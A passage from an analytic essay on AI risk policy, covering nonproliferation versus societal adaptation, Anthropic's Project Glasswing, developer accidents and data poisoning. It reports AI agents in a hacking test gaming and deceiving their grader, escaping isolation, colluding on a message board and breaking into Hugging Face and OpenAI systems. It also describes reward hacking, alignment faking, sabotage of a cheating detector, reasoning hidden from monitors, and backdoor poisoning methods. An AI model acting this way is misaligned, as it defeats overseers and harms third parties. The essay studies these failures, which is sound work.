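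Amodei's race to the top could influence companies that compete with Anthropic for staff and customers. It has much less influence on a military laboratory, which has no customers to lose, and almost none on criminals. A developer of open-weight models might copy the leaders' safety training, but users could remove it afterwards. Protection against these actors would therefore have to come mainly from laws and international agreements, the second and third steps of Amodei's plan.

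The example may understate the leaders' importance, because they will probably reach dangerous capabilities first. For a few months, the risk would depend almost entirely on them. But slowing down would shorten that period. The best Chinese models are six or seven months behind, and a 60-day wait that delayed American companies by 126 days would shrink that lead by about four months if Chinese companies kept going at the same speed. The lead might shrink less, since Chinese companies make some of their progress by distilling American models and would have less to copy.

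Amodei thinks the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions, and he wants export controls to help preserve it. Lifland doubts this is enough, because he expects it to take many years to make the risk very small. By Amodei's own figures, even the year or two he hopes to gain is longer than the present American lead, so democracies could not slow down for that long without losing it unless export controls lengthened the lead or China slowed down too.

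A careful leader could still use a few months' head start to help others protect themselves. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously. It could find flaws in software before less careful developers' models could exploit them, but hospitals, water companies and everyone else would have to install the fixes in time.

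## The case for preparing society

Some people expect dangerous capabilities to spread no matter what leading developers and governments do, so they would put most of their effort into making power companies, hospitals and everyone else harder to hurt. This would limit the harm from dangerous AI but, strictly speaking, would not prevent it.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner thinks an indefinite effort to keep dangerous AI from spreading would fail and would greatly restrict people's freedom. She still accepts most of the case for nonproliferation, agreeing that AI may make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release new biological weapons, that some people will try, and that a single attack could kill thousands or even millions.

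A policy can aim at the frontier, meaning the most advanced models at the time, or at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack the American power grid. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, so a regulator of the frontier can watch a few companies with enormous clusters of chips. But once someone has reached a given capability, the cost for others to match it falls quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company advertised the same performance for a tenth of that.

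Suppose a dangerous capability takes 100,000 chips to train today, and that number falls by a factor of three each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use in MIRI's draft treaty. Developers would need about 400 chips after five years and about two after ten. A regulator trying to keep that capability from terrorists would have to supervise a handful of companies at first, then universities and small businesses, and eventually anyone with a good computer.

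Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium and less enrichment every year. Inspectors could begin by tracking large uranium stocks and enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear technology has not developed that way, but she thinks AI has, since a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

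Whether a control is useful therefore depends on its purpose. Toner thinks chip export controls cannot stop someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but could realistically limit how many actors can train frontier models.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner would instead use the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

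Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability and by forecasting dangerous capabilities more clearly, so that preparations can start sooner. Developers could delay the spread, for example, by keeping frontier models private and releasing open equivalents months or years later. Some AI companies already test how much their models help people make biological weapons. When she wrote, Toner thought such tests gave clear enough warning that models would help novices make known pathogens, and that society should already be preparing.

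How long a buffer needs to be depends on what people have to do in that time. If vaccine factories take five years to build and a capability spreads one year after it appears, forecasters have to predict the capability four years before it appears.

The dispute over nonproliferation is partly about how long it should last. Toner finds that many of its advocates, when pressed, want to delay open releases by only a year or two to give defenders time to adapt, which is close to her own position. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang seem to want nonproliferation to last indefinitely.

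### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Restrictions on AI companies act on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the other three by avoiding dangerous use, defending against it or remedying its effects.

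Suppose terrorists want to use an open-weight model to shut down a power grid. To avoid the attack, governments could agree to track and prosecute cyberterrorists across borders, and grid operators could watch their networks for intruders. To defend against it, operators could use AI to find and patch flaws in their software, and warn one another about new methods of attack so that the same method doesn't work on other companies. If the power goes out anyway, the remedies include backup generators in hospitals, engineers who have practised restarting the grid, and compensation that spreads the cost.

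State hackers have already cut power in Ukrainian cities without help from AI, so most of these measures would be worth having even if AI added little to the danger. The defence and remedy measures help even when no punishment would deter the attacker. A hospital's backup generator, for example, works regardless of who caused the blackout.

Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations and do not estimate how well they would work. They define resilience as a society's capacity to keep adapting, which means repeatedly identifying risks, choosing responses and checking whether they help. They acknowledge that this can be slow. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

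### One chokepoint or many defences

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and a society that had depended on it would have few other protections. Resilience spreads defences across society, so one failure does less harm.

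They do not oppose every restriction. They think voluntary tests before a model's release could give defenders useful time, and regard chip export controls as a modest measure. They want much stronger justification for rules that act before there is clear evidence of harm, burden people other than the wrongdoers, or bypass normal lawmaking. They expect that keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading for long would require governments to license models and restrict open-weight releases, and then to do something similar for the next dual-use technology.

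One of their precedents is encryption, which the American government feared would help criminals communicate in secret. The government therefore restricted exports, proposed built-in access for itself, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and later governments undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

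Their other main precedent is automated software testing. Fuzzers are programs that feed software large numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks, and they have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone can download them, but defenders had better access to their own systems than attackers did, and fuzzers became standard defensive tools.

Encryption is a weak precedent because it mainly protects people. Fuzzers are a closer comparison, but a person still has to turn the crash a fuzzer finds into an attack, whereas the newest AI models can do much of that work as well. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were painful, and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Society recovered from those attacks, but this is encouraging only for dangers that society can recover from.

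Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have neglected resilience. Legislatures have to fund it, agencies have to cooperate, and schools, hospitals and small businesses need help they do not have. The American government is bad at coordinating this kind of work, but it can restrict a few AI companies by executive order. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that governments that fail to invest in resilience may be forced into harsher measures that work less well. The warning is fair, but it also weakens their case, because if governments are too dysfunctional to prepare, the realistic alternative to nonproliferation may be very little preparation.

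### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to use an adaptation buffer deliberately in 2026. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking. Given a program and a short instruction, the model looks for flaws, tests them and returns a working exploit, meaning code that uses a flaw to attack. According to Anthropic, it found a flaw that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

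The twelve launch partners included Anthropic itself, Microsoft, Apple and Google. According to Mosk (2026), *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, IBM joined in May and about 150 more organisations joined in June. Anthropic's terms exclude companies controlled from China or Russia.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds by October.

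Mosk compared public disclosures of software flaws by 13 companies and organisations that had access and by Chinese technology companies that did not. Those with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese companies, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Independent researchers who had specialised in the software of those with access reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese companies' products. Some of this shift may have begun before the project, but it suggests that the benefits spread beyond those with access.

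Publishing a flaw can also help attackers, but Mosk found no increase in the number of flaws that attackers exploited. The data could rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change, and they don't show that attacks fell. The extra flaws were probably ones attackers had not been using, so fixing them will reduce attacks only if attackers would otherwise have found them later. The data also don't show whether users installed the fixes.

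Repairs have been much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked the company to slow down. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reported flaws of all severities by 2 November and knew of patches for 629 (12%).

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a bleaker count from another of Anthropic's records, in which only 217 of 37,966 findings were marked as fixed. Maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them, so the 12% is a better measure of their progress, though the 37,966 findings show how much work is waiting. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that outsiders can see only the open-source part of the project, not the fixes partners quietly make to their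 own products.

Some of the findings also matter less than Anthropic first thought. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the ratings that Claude and the software's maintainers gave the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of them as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3% as serious. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, still considers AI very valuable for finding them.

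### How long the head start lasted

Other companies were not far behind. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Glasswing began. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a small, undefended company network in 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 of 10 for a later version of Mythos Preview.

On 9 June, nine weeks after the launch, Anthropic released a model of similar ability to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that the new model's safeguards pass risky requests to a weaker model. Defenders therefore had a head start of about nine weeks over any attacker who could get around those safeguards, or somewhat more if they were partners who had used Mythos Preview before the announcement.

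An attacker who wanted a model without enforceable safeguards had to wait longer. In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models on hacking tests, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened safeguards and gave selected security partners access. The weights were therefore due nearly five months after Glasswing began. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 further behind the frontier than those tests suggest, which would make it weaker than Mythos Preview.

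Either way, the head start was too short for much of the open-source work. Z.ai's two weeks was about the average time needed to patch one serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. Restricting access can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, it used an earlier Z.ai model because safeguards had stopped American models from helping.

The American government also reacted abruptly, much as Kapoor and Narayanan had feared. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) describe how the White House set up a voluntary process for reviewing models in early June, banned worldwide access to Mythos less than two weeks later, and lifted the ban at the end of the month. They argue that a government without technical staff or agreed tests has few options between doing nothing and cracking down.

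In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic hopes to give defenders a permanent advantage. This is possible for software, because developers can use AI to remove flaws before they release a program, leaving fewer for attackers to find. But they have to keep doing it as attackers' models improve, and old programs will stay in use for years.

### Biology

Preparation is hardest when a technology is offense-dominant, meaning that attacking with it is much cheaper or easier than defending against it. Engineered pathogens may be an example. A software company can write one patch and send it to millions of computers, but a vaccine has to be developed, manufactured and delivered, and people may catch the disease in the meantime.

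Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks' lead may have been enough for companies defending important software against Mythos. They think it would be far too short for biology, and that the United States must build its defences before dangerous models exist, by stockpiling protective equipment and setting up systems to detect new diseases. Toner also suggests work on broad-spectrum antiviral drugs and a universal flu vaccine, which would help against diseases that nobody has identified yet.

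Kapoor and Narayanan are more hopeful because an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as knowledge to make a weapon. Whichever AI model the attacker used, companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers' requests, and governments can track dangerous materials. A defender may need to block only one essential step. But if the attacker can choose among many suppliers, screening has to work at all of them, including those in countries with lax rules, just as the pessimists say prevention has to work at every AI developer.

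Scher and colleagues reject a strategy of building defences because it may fail against some technologies, and one such failure could destroy civilisation. This is a strong objection to relying on preparation alone, but a much weaker one to preparing at all, because even under MIRI's treaty governments could not recall models that people have already downloaded. In one evaluation, the open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky biology tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If people can already misuse a downloaded model, governments can only prepare for that misuse, though they can still choose whether to try to prevent capabilities that no model has yet.

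### Very fast progress

Toner concedes that adaptation may fail if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years. Society may have no time to adapt if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

AI's recent progress in hacking has been hard to predict. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend. A power company that had planned by extrapolating the trend would have had seven months less to prepare than it expected, about the time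 between Glasswing's launch and the November count of patches.

AI can also speed up some of the defensive work. In three weeks, companies used one of Anthropic's publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in code they controlled. Running clinical trials and installing generators will be harder to speed up to the same degree.

Slower AI development would help, but if only the leading companies wait, their lead shrinks and so does the buffer. The followers have to slow down too, or the leaders have to give defenders access to new models while they wait, for the buffer to grow.

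### AI that escapes control

Toner excludes loss of control from her argument. Societies have a lot of experience with the misuse of powerful tools but none with machines more capable than people, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work against such machines.

Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to a gradual loss of control, in which companies, governments and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems to make them better or faster. Governments could avoid this by limiting automation where the stakes are high. They could defend against it by requiring human approval and independent audits. They could remedy it by removing a harmful AI system from its position, but only while people still have the power to do so.

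Better security would also help against AI agents that suddenly escape, as some did in 2026. Patched software would resist an escaped agent as well as it resists a human criminal using the same methods, but it might not resist an agent that could find flaws the defenders had missed.

An adaptation buffer also offers little protection against misaligned models. The buffer gives society time to prepare because criminals have to wait until a dangerous model becomes available. But a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe as soon as its developer has trained it, before anyone outside the company has used it or knows it exists.

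## Can careful developers avoid accidents?

If a model becomes dangerous while its developer is still training or testing it, safety depends on whether the developer can avoid mistakes or notice them in time. The best evidence of whether developers can do this comes from the companies with the most money and the largest safety teams, which have made mistakes at every stage from writing code to releasing a product.

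### Bugs

Developers shape much of a model's behaviour through reinforcement learning. The model tries something, a person or program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called the reward, and a bug in it can efficiently train the model to do the wrong thing.

In 2019 OpenAI researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, to write text that people rated highly. Someone reorganising the code introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever people liked least. Normally that would have produced gibberish, an obvious sign of trouble, but the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty for straying from ordinary language, so the text stayed fluent (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*). Because the researchers had told raters to give very low scores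 to sexually explicit text, the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text.

The researchers were asleep while the model trained and discovered the problem only after the run had finished. The raters had no way to stop the run, so Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving them one, like the cord that lets any worker in a Toyota factory halt the assembly line.

Bugs in modern training can be harder to see. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and automated monitors read it for signs of cheating or worse. Some developers try not to reward or punish this reasoning, because doing so may teach the model to hide its intentions instead of changing them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

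According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the model left 11.2% of its shortcuts unmentioned in its reasoning at the start of training and 36.4% by the end. Words associated with cheating became 61% rarer, while features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's comparison with a similar run whose grader could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

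This kind of bug is hard to notice because anyone who judged the run by what the model wrote would have seen less and less talk of cheating and concluded that training was working. Google measured the effect by going back to a small existing run that wasn't part of any product.

Anthropic has made a related mistake in models it later released. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning had been an input to the reward calculation in about 8% of training episodes. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, points out that the same error affected two earlier models, and that Anthropic had already found a separate, much smaller error of this kind in one of them. Redwood guesses that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was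 responsible for checking them all.

Redwood thinks reading 100 random samples would probably have exposed the larger error. If 8% of samples are faulty, the chance that 100 random samples include no faulty ones is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,000. The smaller error affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, so the same check would miss it at least 99% of the time. Redwood estimates that a fairly reliable automatic check would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. It also says that Anthropic didn't rely heavily on the models' written reasoning when it argued that they were safe.

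### Flawed data and badly chosen rewards

A model can learn behavior its developers didn't intend even when their training code works correctly. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without disclosing the flaw. They then asked the model about unrelated subjects. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave people. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

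The flaws in the code did not cause this on their own, since a model fine-tuned on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class gave no such answers. The original model seems to have learned from its examples that it was the kind of assistant that harms its users, and then acted that way in other contexts. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025) found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to reverse the effect. But somebody has to notice the problem first, whether the bad examples came from a careless contractor or a saboteur.

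Later that year MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that a model could become broadly misaligned without any examples of bad behaviour towards users. They studied reward hacking, getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by making a program's tests report success when the program doesn't work. They gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it on coding tasks they knew it could cheat on, taken from Anthropic's real training programme.

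As soon as the model began to cheat regularly, its misalignment rose on all six of the researchers' tests. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be aligned in roughly half its answers. When they asked for help with a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversation, but much of the misalignment remained when it worked as an agent. A company that tested the model only in conversation would have missed the problem.

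Three measures worked: preventing the cheating, making safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. The third cut misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated almost every time. It probably worked for the same reason as Betley's computer security class: a model that has permission to cheat doesn't learn that it is disobedient.

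The finding has held up only partly. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the study at Britain's AI Security Institute with open-weight models of several sizes. The models consistently learned to cheat but only sometimes became misaligned, according to the summary in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*. The institute also found that a penalty for straying from the original model's behaviour, much like the one in the GPT-2 run, could make a model's written reasoning less faithful to its actual reasoning.

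Cheating can spread to more serious cases even if a model doesn't become hostile in general. In *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers fine-tuned a model to cheat on tasks where cheating did only minor harm. Its rate of successful cheating on tasks where the harm was serious then rose from 28% to 78%. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which probably made the habit easier to transfer. But even without this extra training, three released models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, cheated on more than half of the tasks where cheating meant both causing serious harm and evading oversight.

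A model trained with a badly chosen reward has also reached the public. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and one of the rewards it used in training was based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became so agreeable that it encouraged people's anger and bad decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company released it anyway. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, which it could do only because the model ran on its own computers.

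### The Hugging Face break-in

The most serious accident so far happened during a safety test. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require an agent to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone without internet access. About 95% of the agents later involved in an attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

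Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The trouble had begun in May, during training, when an agent left a note for other agents in a shared service for downloading software. Over the following weeks, agents turned the service into a message board and a route to the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. But when the agents' activity crashed the service in early July, the people who handled the outage didn't understand what the board was or why it mattered. They fixed the flaws they knew about, rebuilt the service and let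 the hacking tests resume, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes without solving the tasks. They wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained the codes, so they looked for ways to deceive it. Some agents assigned work to hundreds of others, and some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group.

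On 10 July an agent found login details for the model-sharing site Hugging Face that had been left exposed on the internet. The next day hundreds of agents began attacking the site, and about 700 eventually took part. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on their search for answers. Either way, the attack was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the grader checked only the code, and the agents could have passed by submitting the codes they already had.

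Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unethical. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in anyway. One stopped because it had no authority to harm a real company's systems, then carried on after another agent posted "GO". A few refused, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

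The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for internal systems. They also copied some private test data to a public page. Between 13 and 19 July they broke into OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or products. Amodei treats the incident as a reason to slow down, though he calls the economic damage minimal.

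Several safeguards failed, and others were missing. The barriers meant to isolate the agents had flaws that nobody knew about. OpenAI had reduced the models' own safeguards to see what the models could do, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI later found that the instructions and software surrounding its public products could cut the models' tendency to attack the infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it didn't run them on these tests. OpenAI says its present monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitors it had in July might have done worse, because OpenAI has studied the incident closely since then.

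METR agreed not to assess the safeguards or how the behaviour arose in training, so the evidence on both comes mainly from OpenAI, although its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* notes that outside security advisers checked key findings. The records were so long that METR's researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. That model had joined in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it was misleading them about it.

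Anthropic's agents have also escaped from their test environments to cheat on tasks, in incidents Amodei considers similar but less severe. METR had already documented dozens of cases of agents defying their developers' or users' intentions, at all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Other companies' agents have improvised message boards too, so the Hugging Face break-in was unusual mainly in its scale.

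### Two readings of the record

An optimist can point out that developers eventually found all these mistakes, that most were easy to fix, and that none did lasting harm. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in training or tests. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company also suspended its largest planned training run of this kind while it gathered more evidence of alignment. Other industries became safe in much the same way, by studying failures and fixing their causes.

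But Hugging Face caught the most serious accident before OpenAI did. It cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's first alert came three days after the announcement and concerned the intrusion into OpenAI's own network. OpenAI connected the two intrusions the next day. Detection therefore depended partly on an outside victim with working defences, which would not help if the first effect of an accident were irreversible.

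The classic argument that some accidents cannot be ruled out comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that a technology is prone to disaster when it is both complex, so that its parts interact in ways nobody anticipated, and tightly coupled, so that one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to intervene. He called serious accidents in such systems "normal" because they result from how the system works. In his view, they may be rare, but no amount of care will eliminate them.

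The Hugging Face incident fits this description well. Impossible tasks, a shared download service and agents trained to cooperate on other work were each fairly harmless, but together they produced an attack that hundreds of agents joined within hours. Perrow also warned that safety devices add complexity and can themselves cause accidents. Google's misapplied penalty is a small example, since it was meant to prevent shortcuts but made them harder to detect.

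A group at the University of California, Berkeley, replied by studying organisations that run dangerous systems with very few disasters. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes American aircraft carriers, where young crews with high turnover launch and land jets on a crowded, moving deck. They train constantly, several people watch each critical step, and even the most junior sailor can halt flight operations. Commercial aviation has an even better record. A passenger's risk of dying fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, according to *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, 2024).

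These examples show that complex, fast-moving systems can become very safe, but AI companies lack some of the conditions that made this possible. Airlines fly the same designs for decades and learned much of what they know from crashes that each killed at most a few hundred people. AI companies replace their models every few months, and their most important lesson might come from an accident that nobody survives. Unlike aircraft, AI systems can also try to deceive their inspectors, as the agents in July tried to deceive their grader.

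In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the American nuclear arsenal, a case closer to the worst AI accidents. He found many dangerous near misses, including several during the Cuban missile crisis, and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better. None of them led to an accidental nuclear war, however, which gives the other theory some support.

Most AI accidents so far can be explained without Perrow's theory. OpenAI had monitors it hadn't switched on, and one of its teams had seen a warning six weeks before the break-in. Anthropic could have found its larger training error by reading a hundred samples. A carrier crew or an airline would call these ordinary management failures, which more careful organisations know how to correct. So the record does little to show that accidents are unavoidable, though it is strong evidence that funding and concern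 about safety have not been enough to avoid them. Competition is one likely reason.

The mistakes could also combine. OpenAI's monitors would have worked in July because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, often believing that the grader wouldn't look at their reasoning. If a bug like Google's had first trained them not to write about it, the same monitors might have detected very little. Monitoring, OpenAI's main remedy for escaping agents, therefore depends on avoiding a mistake that Google made in one training run and Anthropic made in several released models.

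### What evidence would settle it

A record without catastrophes will not soon show whether careful developers can avoid them. Suppose each company has the same independent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. Ten companies would need to go about 30 years without one, or 300 company-years in total, before their record alone could make us 95% confident that this chance is below 1%. The models would change so much in that time that the early years would be weak evidence about the later ones.

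Smaller incidents are more informative because there are more of them. METR wants companies to log cases in which agents clearly violate their developers' or users' intentions, and to open the most serious ones to deeper investigation. Counts alone would mislead because a company that runs ten times as many agents, or looks harder for incidents, will report more. The useful figure is the rate of serious incidents per million hours of agents' work, provided every company defines "serious" the same way and outside evaluators check a sample of the logs. If that rate fell quickly while models became more capable, that would support the optimists.

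It would also help to know who finds each problem and how long that takes. Companies could let evaluators plant harmless faults in training and see whether staff notice. Redwood describes a simple version for the error at Anthropic. A tester would change only the model's written reasoning and check whether the reward changes too. If a company missed many planted faults, it would have little reason to trust its record of finding real ones.

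The causes of new incidents would help show whether they result from carelessness or are what Perrow calls normal accidents. If companies keep repeating known errors, as Anthropic did with its models' reasoning and OpenAI did with the message board, more care would prevent many of them. If companies fix the known causes and serious incidents continue at the same rate for new reasons, Perrow's explanation becomes much more likely. The second pattern would take longer to recognise, because investigators would have to understand each accident well enough to know that nobody could reasonably have prevented it.

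## Can tampering and misuse be stopped?

Even if developers learned to avoid accidents, some people would still want a dangerous AI, and they could get one without building it. They can corrupt the data a developer trains on, alter a model that anyone can download, steal the weights of a better one, or prompt a hosted model into helping them. Developers have a lot of control over their own data and computers, less over their customers, and none over people who have already downloaded a model.

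### Poisoned data

Data poisoning means planting harmful examples in the data a model learns from. Developers take much of that data from the public web, where anyone can publish. The attacker usually wants to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Standard tests are likely to miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

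Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mostly from Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish, so a successfully poisoned model would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

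The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. An earlier study had assumed that attackers controlled 0.1%, which for these models would have meant planting about 155,000 documents of the same length.

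The researchers chose gibberish, a harmless nuisance, because they could measure it easily during training. A more complicated behaviour, such as sabotaging a user's software in certain circumstances, might take many more documents. The researchers didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that companies give a model before release, and earlier studies disagree about this. When the researchers trained another model to switch from English to German at a trigger, further training on clean data slowly weakened the behaviour. Frontier models are also much larger than the ones in the study. The study therefore shows that size alone doesn't protect a model, but not that 250 web pages could make a commercial model harm its users.

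In a second experiment, which came closer to a real danger, the team fine-tuned a small Meta model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. But companies write or buy most of their fine-tuning data, so an attacker would probably need an accomplice among the staff or contractors.

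The rule that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage may not hold for every kind of poison. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes a method that made models praise Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan. It worked as well with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000. If an attacker needs to poison such a large share of the data, a big dataset is good protection.

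Developers can screen their data, but two results from late 2026 show how screening can fail. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi et al., 2026) describes a stress test at Anthropic in which researchers had Claude write training data that passed a monitor similar to the company's own and still made a small research model misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that poisoned data with little effect by itself can create a backdoor once a developer mixes it with clean data of the same kind.

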